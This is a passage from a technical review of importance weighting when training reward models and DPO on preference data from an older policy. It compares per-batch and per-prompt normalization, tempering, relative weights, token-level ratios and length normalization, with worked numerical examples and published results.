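where ε is a tiny constant, by default 10⁻⁸. Multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies m and √v by the same constant, and the step stays the same unless the gradients are so small that ε matters. AdamW also shrinks the parameters in a separate operation that doesn't involve the loss, so the strength of this regularization doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Gradient clipping is the main exception, because it acts before AdamW sees the gradient. If the raw weights are large enough that clipping shrinks almost every batch's gradient to the same norm, it removes much of the difference between heavily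 and lightly weighted batches.

AdamW limits the effect of weight differences between batches but does not cancel it. With the default settings (averaging rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v), a single batch whose gradient is far larger than all the others moves any parameter by a total of at most about 32 times the learning rate, however large the batch's weight. It also leaves v high, which makes updates from later batches smaller for a thousand steps or more.

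### Normalizing within each mini-batch

Training uses a small batch of pairs at a time, and dividing the weights in each batch by their mean is simple. The divisor then differs from batch to batch, so it no longer cancels. Suppose pairs 1 to 3 form one batch and pairs 4 and 5 form another.

| Pair | Raw weight | Divided by the dataset mean | Divided by the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0016 | 0.040 |
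| 2 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.085 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 4.65 | 1.91 |

Pair 3 now counts for more than pair 5, although its true weight is 55 times smaller. Pair 4 drops below pair 2 because it shares a batch with pair 5. Shuffling the data between epochs evens out the effect of which pairs share a batch, but it doesn't restore the original weights. Averaged over all ten ways of splitting the five pairs into a batch of three and a batch of two, pair 5 has a scaled weight of 2.52, about half of the total, compared with 93% when all five pairs are divided by the same number.

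In a batch of m pairs, no scaled weight can exceed m, so the batch size works as a soft cap. Every batch also gets the same total weight, even if π would be unlikely to write any of its responses. On average, training minimizes the expected value of L̂_SN on m pairs, which has a bias of order 1/m when the weights are mild. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this bias, because m stays the same. With batches of one pair, every scaled weight is 1, so the weighting has no effect.

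This can happen by accident. When memory is short, developers often split a batch into smaller pieces, or spread it over several processors, and add up the gradients. If the program divides by the mean weight of each piece, m is the size of the piece, which may be only one or two pairs. Developers can avoid the problem by computing the mean weight of the whole dataset once and using it in every batch.

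### Normalizing within each prompt

Some preference datasets have several pairs for each prompt. The pair weights average 1 under μ for each prompt separately, so weighting leaves each prompt's share of the data unchanged on average. In a finite dataset the shares do change, because a few prompts happen to have pairs with very large weights.

Suppose one prompt has two pairs with log-weights 4 and 3, and another has two with log-weights −1 and −2. If the developer divides all four weights by their total, the first prompt gets 99.3% of the weight. If the developer instead divides each prompt's weights by that prompt's own total, each prompt gets half, and its two pairs split that half 73% to 27%. Normalizing within prompts restores the data's mix of prompts and keeps only the weight differences between pairs for the same prompt.

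The second prompt's pairs have small weights because π rarely writes such responses, but after the division they together count as much as the first prompt's. With k pairs per prompt, the bias is again of order 1/k at best. With one pair per prompt, every weight becomes 1, so the weighting has no effect. If the developer also wants to correct for a change in which prompts people send, the weights for that change have to be applied after the division, which would otherwise cancel them.

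*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines normalization within prompts with clipping, though for a language model and not a reward model. Its method, CoKL, adds a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the relative probabilities of correct responses close to those of a reference model. The penalty requires an average over correct responses from the current model, but the available responses may come from an older version. CoKL therefore weights each correct response by the ratio of the two versions' probabilities for the whole response, clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Incorrect responses get weight zero. CoKL then divides each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt, and no gradient flows through the result.

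If ε were 0.2, one correct response could count for at most 1.5 times as much as another to the same prompt, so the weights would be nearly equal. The divisor also estimates, up to a factor of the group size, how often the current model answers the prompt correctly, which is unknown and differs between prompts. Reward modeling doesn't need such an estimate, because the true mean weight for preference pairs is known to be 1. In the paper's experiments, CoKL balanced new skills against old ones better than existing penalties did, but the experiments compared whole penalties, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights.

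### Propensity overfitting

Swaminathan and Joachims adopted self-normalization to solve a problem in learning from logs that they call propensity overfitting. An ad server's log, for instance, shows whether a person clicked on the displayed ad, but not whether they would have clicked on other ads. To train a new policy on such a log, they weight each recorded loss by the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old system's. These weights depend on the new policy, so training can lower the estimated loss by changing the weights instead of making the policy choose better actions.

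Their example has k possible inputs and k possible actions. The loss is −2 when the action matches the input and −1 otherwise, and the old system chose actions uniformly at random. Suppose every input in the log is different. A policy that repeats the logged action for each input has a weight of k on every entry, so its estimated loss is −k or lower. With k = 100 the estimate is at most −100, although no policy can have a true loss below −2. If 2 is added to every loss, a policy can instead get a low estimate by avoiding every logged action. Its weights are all zero, so its estimated loss is zero, the same as the best policy's.

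The average weight of any fixed policy should be close to 1, so a large deviation is a sign of propensity overfitting. Swaminathan and Joachims tested for this on four multi-label classification datasets, using a method that caps the weights and penalizes variance. Without self-normalization, the average unclipped weight of the learned policy was between 0.00 and 0.27 when they shifted the losses to be positive, and between 1.2 and 5.4 when they shifted them to be negative. With self-normalization, it stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 in both cases. Self-normalization also lowered the test error on all four datasets, for example from 4.52 to 3.88 on one and from 2.15 to 2.07 on another. The variance penalty was still needed, since removing it raised the error on the second of these datasets from 2.07 to 3.61.

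Propensity overfitting does not arise in ordinary reward model training, because the reward model's parameters appear in the loss ℓ but not in the weights w. Changing the reward model therefore cannot change the total weight, so there is no such overfitting for self-normalization to correct. Propensity overfitting can arise in IS-DPO if gradients flow through the weights, because training can then reduce the loss by making the old pairs improbable.

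Comparing caps by their weighted loss on held-out pairs can favor a worse reward model, because a lower cap reduces the total weight and with it the loss. Dividing the loss by the total weight removes this advantage.

### Estimated weights in importance-weighted DPO

A developer who knows both language models can compute the weights directly. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate them from samples, subject to the requirement that they average 1. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) describes a standard method, KLIEP, which chooses the weights that bring the reweighted data closest to the target in KL divergence while requiring the reweighted distribution to sum to 1. The paper also shows that estimated ratios fail when the distributions are far apart. For two normal distributions with unit variance and means m and −m, the number of samples needed to avoid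 very inaccurate ratios grows exponentially with m². According to *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023), no unbiased estimator of importance weights is known, but the weighted loss converges to the right value if the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, use estimated weights in DPO, a method they call IW-DPO. It addresses a broader problem than drift between two policies, because the prompts, responses and preference labels may all differ between training and deployment. The developer has a small validation set of labeled pairs from deployment. The weight of a training pair is the joint probability of its prompt, responses and label in deployment, divided by their joint probability in training.

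Estimating a ratio over whole texts is very hard, so IW-DPO first reduces each pair to one or two numbers. One version uses the pair's current DPO loss, and the other uses the two responses' current DPO scores. A density-ratio estimator then compares how these numbers are distributed in the training and validation pairs, and the resulting weights multiply the DPO loss. The weights change during training because the language model changes.

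IW-DPO builds on dynamic importance weighting, which *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image classifiers. For every mini-batch, dynamic weighting solves for weights that make the training batch resemble a validation batch. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the batch's mean weight must be within a small tolerance of 1. This combines a cap with normalization per mini-batch. If IW-DPO keeps these constraints, no batch can count for much more than another, even if its pairs are more relevant to deployment.

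Lodkaew and colleagues report in a poster an overall win rate about 4% higher than standard DPO's. They simulated three shifts between training and deployment data. In the first, the training data mixed harmless and harmful responses, and the deployment data had only harmless ones. In the second, the training data mixed science and science-fiction questions, and the deployment data had only science questions. In the third, the training data mixed preference labels from American and Indian culture, and the deployment data had Indian labels. The gain was smaller in the third shift. The choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference, and performance fell as the shift became more severe.

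Weighting can still help under a constraint on each batch, as a later version of dynamic weighting shows. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep a running weight for every training example and adjust it slightly whenever the example comes up, instead of solving for new weights each time. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories, after corrupting 40% of the training labels at random. Accuracy was 57.7% with equal weights and between 63.3% and 65.9% with four versions of their method.

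Random label errors are a favorable case, though, because nearly every batch contains both correct and incorrect labels, and weights that compare examples within a batch can separate them. But after a language model has drifted far from μ, most batches of preference pairs contain no pair typical of π, so dividing by the batch mean raises the weights of pairs that should count for almost nothing.

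## Tempered weights and relative weights

Tempering and relative weights shrink large weights, as dividing by the batch mean does. But they apply one fixed formula to every pair, so a pair's weight doesn't depend on which other pairs are in its batch.

### Raising weights to a power

Tempering replaces each pair's weight w with w^η, where η is between 0 and 1, which multiplies the log-weight by η. Training is unweighted at η = 0 and uses the raw weights at η = 1. The idea goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Later papers often call it flattening and use other letters for the exponent, such as γ in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021). Length-normalized weights are a special case with η = 1/length.

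A tempered loss is an exact importance-weighted loss for a different target. Let μ and π stand for the probabilities of a whole pair under the two policies, and define the intermediate distribution

p_η = μ^(1−η) π^η / Z, where Z = E_μ[w^η].

Since w^η × μ = μ^(1−η) π^η = Z × p_η, it follows that

E_μ[w^η ℓ] = Z × E_{p_η}[ℓ].

The constant Z doesn't depend on the reward model, so it doesn't change which reward model minimizes the loss. With unlimited data, training with w^η gives the reward model that fits best on pairs from p_η. Tempering is biased because it fits the reward model on pairs from p_η instead of π.

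In the coin-flip example, μ's coin is fair and π's odds of heads are 7 to 3. Tempering raises those odds to the power η. At η = 0.5 the odds are about 1.53 to 1, and the weights correct exactly for a coin that lands heads 60.4% of the time. For 100 flips, ESS/n rises from 3.6×10⁻⁷ to 1.4%.

Tempering has a similar interpretation for language models. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model μ. If training reached the exact optimum, π would be proportional to μ × exp(r/β), and the intermediate distribution would be proportional to μ × exp(ηr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/η. Tempering with η = 0.25 would therefore correspond to the optimal policy for the same reward under a penalty four times as strong. Real training stops short of the optimum, so this is only a guide.

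Tempering also changes the mix of prompts. Raw pair weights average 1 for every prompt, but tempered weights average less than 1, and the average falls as the two policies diverge on that prompt. In the lognormal model the average is exp(−η(1−η)s²/2). At η = 0.25 that is 0.69 for a prompt where π has drifted by 1 nat per response and 0.15 where it has drifted by 5 nats. So tempering reduces the influence of the prompts where the policy has changed most and a correction matters most. Normalizing the weights within each prompt can undo this, but only with many pairs per prompt.

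### How much the exponent buys

If log w is normal under μ with variance s², then log w^η is normal with variance η²s², and the formula for effective sample size gives

ESS/n = exp(−η²s²).

The exponent enters squared, so moderate tempering has a large effect. In the table, s² is four times the drift per response, as before.

| η | Drift of 1 nat per response (s = 2) | 5 nats (s = 4.5) | 10 nats (s = 6.3) | 20 nats (s = 8.9) |
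|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2×10⁻⁹ | 4×10⁻¹⁸ | 2×10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 2×10⁻⁹ |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 82% | 67% | 45% |

To hold ESS/n fixed, a developer has to shrink η in proportion to 1/s, or equivalently to the inverse square root of the drift. An ESS/n of 10% requires η = 0.76 at a drift of 1 nat per response, 0.34 at 5 nats and 0.17 at 20. A developer who retrains the reward model several times as the policy moves therefore can't keep both the exponent and the effective sample size constant. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 in their language-model experiments, far below any exponent in the table.

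In the lognormal model, a small η corrects for only a small part of the shift from μ to π. The mean log-weight is (η − ½)s² under p_η, compared with −s²/2 under μ and +s²/2 under π, so η is the fraction of the distance between the two means that the correction covers. The KL divergence from μ to p_η is η² times the full divergence from μ to π, and the divergence between p_η and π is (1 − η)² times the full one.

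At a drift of 5 nats per response and η = 0.25, the intermediate distribution is 0.6 nats per pair from μ and 5.6 nats per pair from π. Its overlap with π, the sum over pairs of the smaller of the two probabilities, is only 9%, compared with 2.5% for the unweighted data. Raising η to 0.5 increases the overlap to 26% but leaves an ESS/n of 0.7%. No exponent gives both a close target and a usable sample at this drift. At 1 nat per response the choice is much easier, because η = 0.5 gives an ESS/n of 37% and an overlap of 62%.

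### Relative weights

Relative weights put a limit on the ratio by changing its denominator. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, proposed dividing by a mixture of the two distributions instead of by one of them alone. In the notation that Ackermann and colleagues use for reward models, α is the share of the data policy in the mixture, and the weight is

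w_α = π / (αμ + (1 − α)π) = w / (α + (1 − α)w) = 1 / (α/w + 1 − α).

The term α/w is positive, so w_α is below 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, no pair can have a weight above 10, however improbable it was under μ. At α = 1 the weights equal the raw weights, and at α = 0 they all equal 1.

Yamada and colleagues wanted to estimate the ratio from samples when neither distribution is known. They showed that their estimator's convergence speed depends on the largest value of the ratio, which can be infinite even for two normal distributions. Using the relative ratio instead caps that value and makes the function smoother. A reward model developer who can compute both policies' probabilities doesn't need to estimate the ratio, so the remaining benefit of the relative version is that it limits the variance.

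The relative weight would be an exact importance weight if the data really came from the mixture. Suppose people had labeled pairs from both policies, with 90% of the pairs from μ and 10% from π. Weighting all of them by w_α with α = 0.9 would give an unbiased estimate of the loss under π. With labels only for μ's responses, the denominator no longer matches the way the data arose. The target is then proportional to

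w_α × μ = 1 / (α/π + (1 − α)/μ),

a weighted harmonic mean of π and μ, where tempering uses a weighted geometric mean. For α = 0.9, the target is about 10μ on pairs that π strongly favors and about 1.1π on pairs that π has abandoned, before normalization.

The limit of 10 holds only if the mixture is defined over whole pairs. If a program instead computes a relative weight for each response and multiplies the two, the limit is 10 × 10 = 100.

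Papers differ on which distribution's share α denotes. In Yamada and colleagues' definition, α is the share of the numerator's distribution, so the limit is 1/α. Kimura and Hino follow that convention in their survey, with λ for α, while *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) uses λ for the share of the training distribution. A developer who copies α = 0.9 from Ackermann and colleagues into code that uses Yamada's convention gets a limit of 1.11 instead of 10, which allows almost no up-weighting. On the five-pair dataset, the ESS is 1.89 with the intended limit and 4.25 with the accidental one. Checking the largest possible weight against the intended limit catches the error.

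Limiting the weights doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size. In the lognormal model with α = 0.9, ESS/n is about 21% at a drift of 1 nat per response and 1.4% at 5 nats. At 5 nats the typical pair from μ has a weight of about 0.00005, and its relative weight is about the same, so a few pairs with weights near 10 still dominate the rest.

### The shapes compared

The table shows what each device does to the same raw weights. The settings give clipping and relative weighting the same upper limit.

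| Raw weight | Clipped at 10 | Relative, α = 0.9 | Tempered, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 |

Clipping loses the ranking among the pairs that π favors most because it sets all their weights to the cap. Relative weighting is a smooth version of clipping. It reaches half its limit at a raw weight of 9 and increases small weights by at most 11%. It preserves the ranking of pairs, but a pair with a raw weight of 10,000 counts for only 9% more than a pair with a raw weight of 100.

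Tempering raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, which moves both large and small weights toward 1 and preserves their ranking. With η = 0.25, a hundredfold difference between two raw weights becomes a 3.2-fold difference, whatever their size. Tempered weights have no upper limit, although a raw weight must reach 10,000 for its tempered weight to reach 10. Tempering also replaces the largest weight W in Ackermann and colleagues' error bound with W^η. At 1 nat of drift, the largest weight in their dataset would be around 1,000, which tempering with η = 0.25 reduces to about 5.6.

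The compression of small weights is what most separates tempering from the other two devices, as the five pairs show.

| Treatment | Share of the pair with log-weight −4 | Share of the pair with log-weight 4 | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.03% | 93% | 1.15 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.1% | 71% | 1.83 |
| Relative, α = 0.9 | 0.2% | 70% | 1.89 |
| Tempered, η = 0.25 | 6% | 44% | 3.51 |

Tempering gives the highest ESS, partly because it reduces the last pair's share of the total weight and partly because it increases the share of pairs that π would almost never generate. The pair with log-weight −4 is 55 times less likely under π than under μ, yet it has 6% of the total weight after tempering. A developer who is mostly worried about a few mislabeled pairs with huge weights can limit them with a cap or a relative weight while still giving μ's obsolete responses almost no weight. When nearly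 all of the data are obsolete, this leaves too few labels to train on, and only tempering gives the obsolete pairs enough weight to be useful.

Kimura and Hino list relative weights as computationally more stable because the other formulas contain the raw density ratio w. In 32-bit arithmetic, computing w from log w overflows when log w exceeds about 89. For language models, the advantage of relative weights mostly disappears if the program computes the tempered weight w^η as exp(η × log w), without computing w itself.

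The two devices can also go together. Ackermann and colleagues used flattened relative weights, with α = 0.9 alongside their very small η.

### Why an intermediate exponent can beat the exact one

Shimodaira compared weightings by the fitted model's expected loss on the target distribution. He showed that when the model is misspecified, the density ratio is the best weight as the dataset grows without limit. When the model can represent the truth, uniform weights are best, because every weighting converges to the true parameters and the unweighted fit is the least noisy. For datasets of moderate size, the best weight lies between these two, and he chose it with a variant of an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss from the training data.

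A short calculation shows why the in-between case arises. Let the excess loss be the fitted model's loss under π minus the best achievable loss under π. For a model with a fixed number of parameters and a large n,

excess loss ≈ A(η) + B(η)/n.

A(η) is the excess loss of the model that fits the intermediate distribution perfectly. It doesn't shrink with more data, and it is zero at η = 1. B(η) measures the noise in the fit. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) derives the distribution of the fitted parameters in linear regression for a fixed exponent. Its variance contains averages weighted by w^(2η), so a larger exponent makes the fit more sensitive to pairs with large ratios.

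Near η = 1, A behaves like a(1 − η)², because the loss under π is flat at its own minimum. If noise increases with η, then B falls roughly in a straight line as η drops below 1, like B(1) − b(1 − η). Minimizing the sum gives

1 − η ≈ b/(2an).

Lowering η slightly from 1 adds almost no bias and reduces variance somewhat, so the raw ratio is not the best weight for any finite dataset of this kind. The best exponent moves toward 1 as n grows. If the model is correctly specified, a is zero, the calculation doesn't apply, and uniform weights are best.

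The calculation assumes that B(η)/n is small. Near η = 1 at 5 nats of drift, no realistic preference dataset is large enough to make it small, so the calculation fails for the same reason as the expansion of the self-normalized average. The calculation supports using some intermediate exponent but doesn't determine which one.

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fitted a straight line to 150 noisy samples of the curve sin(πx)/(πx). The training inputs were normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs were normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. These distributions imply an ESS of about 10 points with raw weights and about 24 with η = 0.5. On the sample they plotted, η = 0.5 worked very well compared with 0 and 1. They caution that the best exponent varies between random samples, and they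 choose it by cross-validation with weighted validation errors.

### Optimal weights that differ from the ratio

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, worked out the best weights exactly in a simple case. The data come from two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant, and a linear regression with a single intercept has to serve both. The second group makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the target population. The usual weights make the second group count as though its share were p_te. Holstege and colleagues instead choose the share p that minimizes the expected squared error on the target population, and for large n they find

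p* = (p_te + κ p_tr) / (1 + κ), where κ = σ²(d + 1) / [n D² p_tr(1 − p_tr)].

Here σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of features and D is the difference between the groups' intercepts. (They write η for κ, which is unrelated to the tempering exponent.) The best share is a weighted average of the two groups' actual and target proportions. It moves toward the unweighted share when the noise is large, there are many features, the groups differ little or the second group is rare in training. It approaches p_te as n grows. If D = 0, a single intercept is correct for both groups, κ is infinite and the unweighted fit is best, which agrees with Shimodaira.

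For example, suppose there are 50 features, σ² = 1, D = 1, and a second group that makes up 10% of the training data but 50% of the target. The likelihood ratios are 5 for the second group and 0.56 for the first. With 1,000 training points the best share is 0.36, so the best weights are 3.6 and 0.72. With only two groups, any weights between uniform and exact are tempered weights up to a constant, and the best weights here correspond to η = 0.73. With 10,000 points the best share is 0.48 and η is 0.96. The shortfall of η from 1 drops to about a seventh as the data grow tenfold, close to the 1/n rate calculated above.

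When no formula is available, Holstege and colleagues estimate the weights from data. They set aside part of the training data for validation, weight it with the true likelihood ratios, and search for the training weights whose fitted model has the lowest validation loss. They tested the procedure on image and text benchmarks, retraining only the last layer of each network. Accuracy generally improved for both the target population as a whole and the worst-performing group, and it improved more when the training set or the smallest group was small.

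These statistical results are for a few known groups with mild likelihood ratios, and they are harder to apply to preference pairs. The optimal weights would differ even more from the raw ratios there, because the ratios span a much wider range than 0.56 to 5. But a validation loss that uses the raw ratios has the same variance problem as the training loss, so at 5 nats of drift, a few held-out pairs would determine which exponent looked best.

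*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* proposes averaging models fitted with different exponents, because selecting a single exponent from limited data can give unstable results. The best exponent depends on the severity of the shift, the size of the ratios, the noise and the degree of misspecification, and a developer knows few of these in advance. For reward models, averaging would mean training several networks on the same pairs and combining their scores, which would take several times the compute of training one.

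## Weights per token, per response and per unit of length

The tempering described so far raises every pair's weight to the same power, while length normalization raises each response's weight to the power 1/length, so the exponent varies between responses. Other methods weight single tokens or segments of a response. Which of these weights makes sense depends on the loss, and most published tests use losses other than the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model.

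### What each ratio corrects

The ratio ρₜ is the probability of a response's t-th token under π divided by its probability under μ, both given the tokens before it. The full weight of a T-token response is the product of all T ratios, and other weights keep only some of them. Multiplying a quantity by one of the weights below and averaging over responses from μ gives its average over responses generated as the table's last column describes.

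| Weight | Formula | How the responses are written |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | ρ₁ × … × ρ_T | π writes every token |
| Prefix | ρ₁ × … × ρₜ | π writes the first t tokens and μ writes the rest |
| Suffix | ρₜ₊₁ × … × ρ_T | μ writes the first t tokens and π writes the rest |
| Single token | ρₜ | π writes token t and μ writes all the others |
| Length-normalized | (ρ₁ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T) | they come from an intermediate distribution, usually close to μ (after normalization) |

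The first four rows follow from the fact that ρₜ averages 1 over the tokens that μ might write next, whatever tokens came before. A loss that involves only the first t tokens therefore doesn't need the later ratios, which would add noise without correcting anything. In the coin-flip example, the full weight of 100 flips has a second moment of 2.8 million, but a loss on the first ten flips needs only the prefix weight, whose second moment is 1.16 to the power 10, or 4.4.

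A single-token ratio has the smallest variance, but it does not correct for changes in the distribution of earlier tokens. If π and μ differ by at most Δ in their choice of any one token, their distributions over the first t − 1 tokens can differ by up to about (t − 1)Δ. These differences add up over a response of T tokens, so *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives the bias of token-level weights as O(T²Δ). The bias can be negligible when two programs run the same model with slightly different rounding, but not after a long run of reinforcement learning.

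### Why the Bradley-Terry loss needs the full ratio

A reward model usually gives a whole response one score, so the loss on a pair depends on every token of both responses. This loss has no per-token terms that a prefix weight or a single-token ratio could multiply. Converting an average over μ's pairs into an average over π's requires weighting each pair's loss by the product of the two full response ratios.

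Token weights suit losses that are sums over tokens or steps. Supervised fine-tuning sums the negative log-probability of each token, and a policy gradient sums each token's log-probability times its advantage. A process reward model's loss is also such a sum, because the model scores each step of a solution separately. If annotators judge a step from the problem and the steps so far, the prefix weight up to that step is exact. If the label instead records whether the final answer was right, it depends on later steps generated by μ, and the developer needs the full ratio.

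A developer can also clip each token's ratio and then multiply the clipped ratios together. Chen and colleagues point out that multiplying the ratios makes the tail of the one-step ratio matter more than its mean, which is an argument for clipping per token. But small errors in the average also compound. In the coin-flip example, the ratios are 1.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails.

| Clipping of each flip's ratio | Average weight, 20 flips | Average weight, 100 flips | Chance of heads in the weighted data | ESS/n, 100 flips |
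|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.00004% |
| At most 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 67% | 0.003% |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 2% |

With only an upper limit, the average ratio per flip falls to 0.9, so long sequences lose almost all their weight. A floor on whole-response weights does little to reduce the variance, but a floor on token ratios matters a lot because the product depends on every factor. In this example, the symmetric limits keep the average at 1. In general, a token clip favors short or long responses, depending on whether it changes the high ratios or the low ratios more.

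### Length normalization is tempering with a varying exponent

Two responses of 20 and 200 tokens, each with an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token, have full weights of e¹ and e¹⁰, or about 2.7 and 22,000. Length normalization raises the first weight to the power 1/20 and the second to the power 1/200, so both become e^0.05, or about 1.05.

Because the exponent varies with response length, the weighted data don't follow any single intermediate distribution p_η. In the lognormal model, normalization covers 5% of the distance from μ to π for 20-token responses and 0.5% for 200-token ones. If π has drifted by 0.05 nats per token (5 nats for a 100-token response), the middle 98% of normalized weights run from 0.81 to 1.12 for 20-token responses and from 0.90 to 1.00 for 200-token ones. The ESS is above 99% of n in both groups, so training on these weights is nearly the same as unweighted training.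 The exponent of 0.001 that Ackermann and colleagues used corrects even less for any response under 1,000 tokens.

One advantage of length normalization over a cap or a fixed exponent is that it treats short and long responses alike. If both policies write answers of the same lengths, full weights average 1 at every length and so don't change the mix of lengths, but capping and tempering do. The table gives the average weight of a single response at the same drift of 0.05 nats per token.

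| Treatment | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Tempered, η = 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Length-normalized | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Capping weights at 10 leaves 200-token responses with about a thirteenth of the influence of 20-token responses, although π produces each length as often as μ does. A developer who caps full weights may therefore unintentionally train the reward model mostly on short answers.

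Length normalization fails in the opposite case, when π writes longer or shorter answers than μ. The full ratio includes the ratio for the token that ends a response. Among responses of a given length, the average full ratio is π's probability of that length divided by μ's. Suppose that the two policies differ only in when they stop. After every token, μ stops with probability 1%, so its answers average 100 tokens. One version of π stops with probability 0.5%, so its answers average 200 tokens, and another stops with probability 2%, so its answers average 50.

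| Response length | π averages 200 tokens: full weight | Normalized | π averages 50 tokens: full weight | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

With full weights and enough data, the average length in the weighted dataset would be 200 or 50 tokens. With normalized weights it is 102 or 97. Normalization has removed almost the whole correction, even though the drift is only 0.3 nats per response in one case and 0.2 in the other, small enough for much stronger weights. (In the longer case the full weight has infinite variance if responses can be arbitrarily long, but a limit of 1,000 tokens brings ESS/n for single responses to a workable 28%.)

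Developers can normalize a pair's weight by length for each response separately or for the pair as a whole. Suppose a 20-token response has a total log-ratio of −10 and a 200-token response has one of +10. The full pair weight is e⁰ = 1. Normalizing each response separately and multiplying the results gives exp(−0.5 + 0.05) = 0.64, because the short response's log-ratio is much larger in magnitude per token. Dividing the pair's total log-ratio by its 220 tokens and then exponentiating gives 1. The two methods can rank pairs differently, so a paper or program that reports "length-normalized weights" for pairs needs to specify which one it uses.

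Under the lognormal model, an exponent proportional to 1/√T, instead of 1/T, is a possible compromise. The variance of a full log-weight grows in proportion to length, so this exponent keeps the effective sample size the same at every length. At 0.05 nats per token, exponents of 0.59 for 20 tokens and 0.19 for 200 tokens both give an ESS/n of 50% for single responses. Normalization by 1/T shrinks the long responses' weights much more than variance control requires. The 1/√T rule is derived from the model and is not a tested recipe, and average weights would still fall with length unless the developer rescaled them.

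### Evidence from DPO

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies length-normalized weights to DPO so that old preference pairs count as though the current model had written them. Sampling new pairs from that model and keeping only those the dataset already labels would produce each pair in proportion to π(a_w | x) × π(a_l | x), so *WPO* multiplies the pair's loss by this product. Because the raw product is tiny and varies enormously, it replaces each probability with the geometric mean of that response's token probabilities. No gradient flows through the weights.

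Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) leaves the data policy μ out of its weights. Suppose π assigns two responses equal probability, but μ generates one of them ten times as often. That response then appears about ten times as often in the dataset, and WPO gives every copy of both responses the same weight. A true importance weight would cancel the imbalance. Ackermann and colleagues make the same objection formally, stating that the WPO weight is a valid off-policy correction only if μ was uniform.

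Zhou and colleagues also found that the plain geometric mean can give low weights even to a language model's own outputs, because the model is less confident on some prompts than on others. Their fix, sampled alignment, divides each token's probability by Σπ(v)², summed over the vocabulary, which is the expected probability of a token drawn from π. Greedy alignment divides by the probability of the most likely token instead. Both denominators are computed from π, so neither provides information about μ.

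They trained on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs that other models had written, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The scores below are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Starting model | DPO | WPO with sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% (0.7) | 24.4% (1.4) |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 28.2% (0.5) | 33.8% (1.3) |

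On Mistral, WPO scored 22.0% without alignment and 23.0% with greedy alignment, so well over half of its gain over DPO depended on alignment. WPO won 60% and 58% of direct comparisons with DPO on MT-bench, although the average MT-bench scores hardly differed. When the training pairs included responses from the starting model, WPO's gain over DPO was about the same on Mistral, from 37.9% to 42.0%, but much smaller on Llama, from 44.2% to 45.8%.

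Ackermann and colleagues ran WPO as a baseline and judged the outputs with a gold reward model. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, WPO won 47.0% of comparisons against the reference summaries, compared with 43.7% for DPO, over three seeds. In single-seed runs on three larger models, WPO's win rate differed from DPO's by −0.3 to +1.2 percentage points. On a chatbot task, WPO did worse than DPO with both models they tried (10.9% against 12.4%, and 64.5% against 67.6%). The benefit of WPO seems to depend on the task and the data, and it was small or absent in most of these runs.

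Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its two responses. Using only the rejected response's weight did about as well as using both. Using only the preferred response's weight did worse than full WPO and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. They conclude that resembling the model's own outputs matters more for the rejected response than for the preferred one. This finding is probably specific to DPO, which directly lowers the probability of the rejected response. A reward model only learns which of two responses scores higher, and its pair weight treats both responses alike, so it gives no similar reason to drop one of the ratios.

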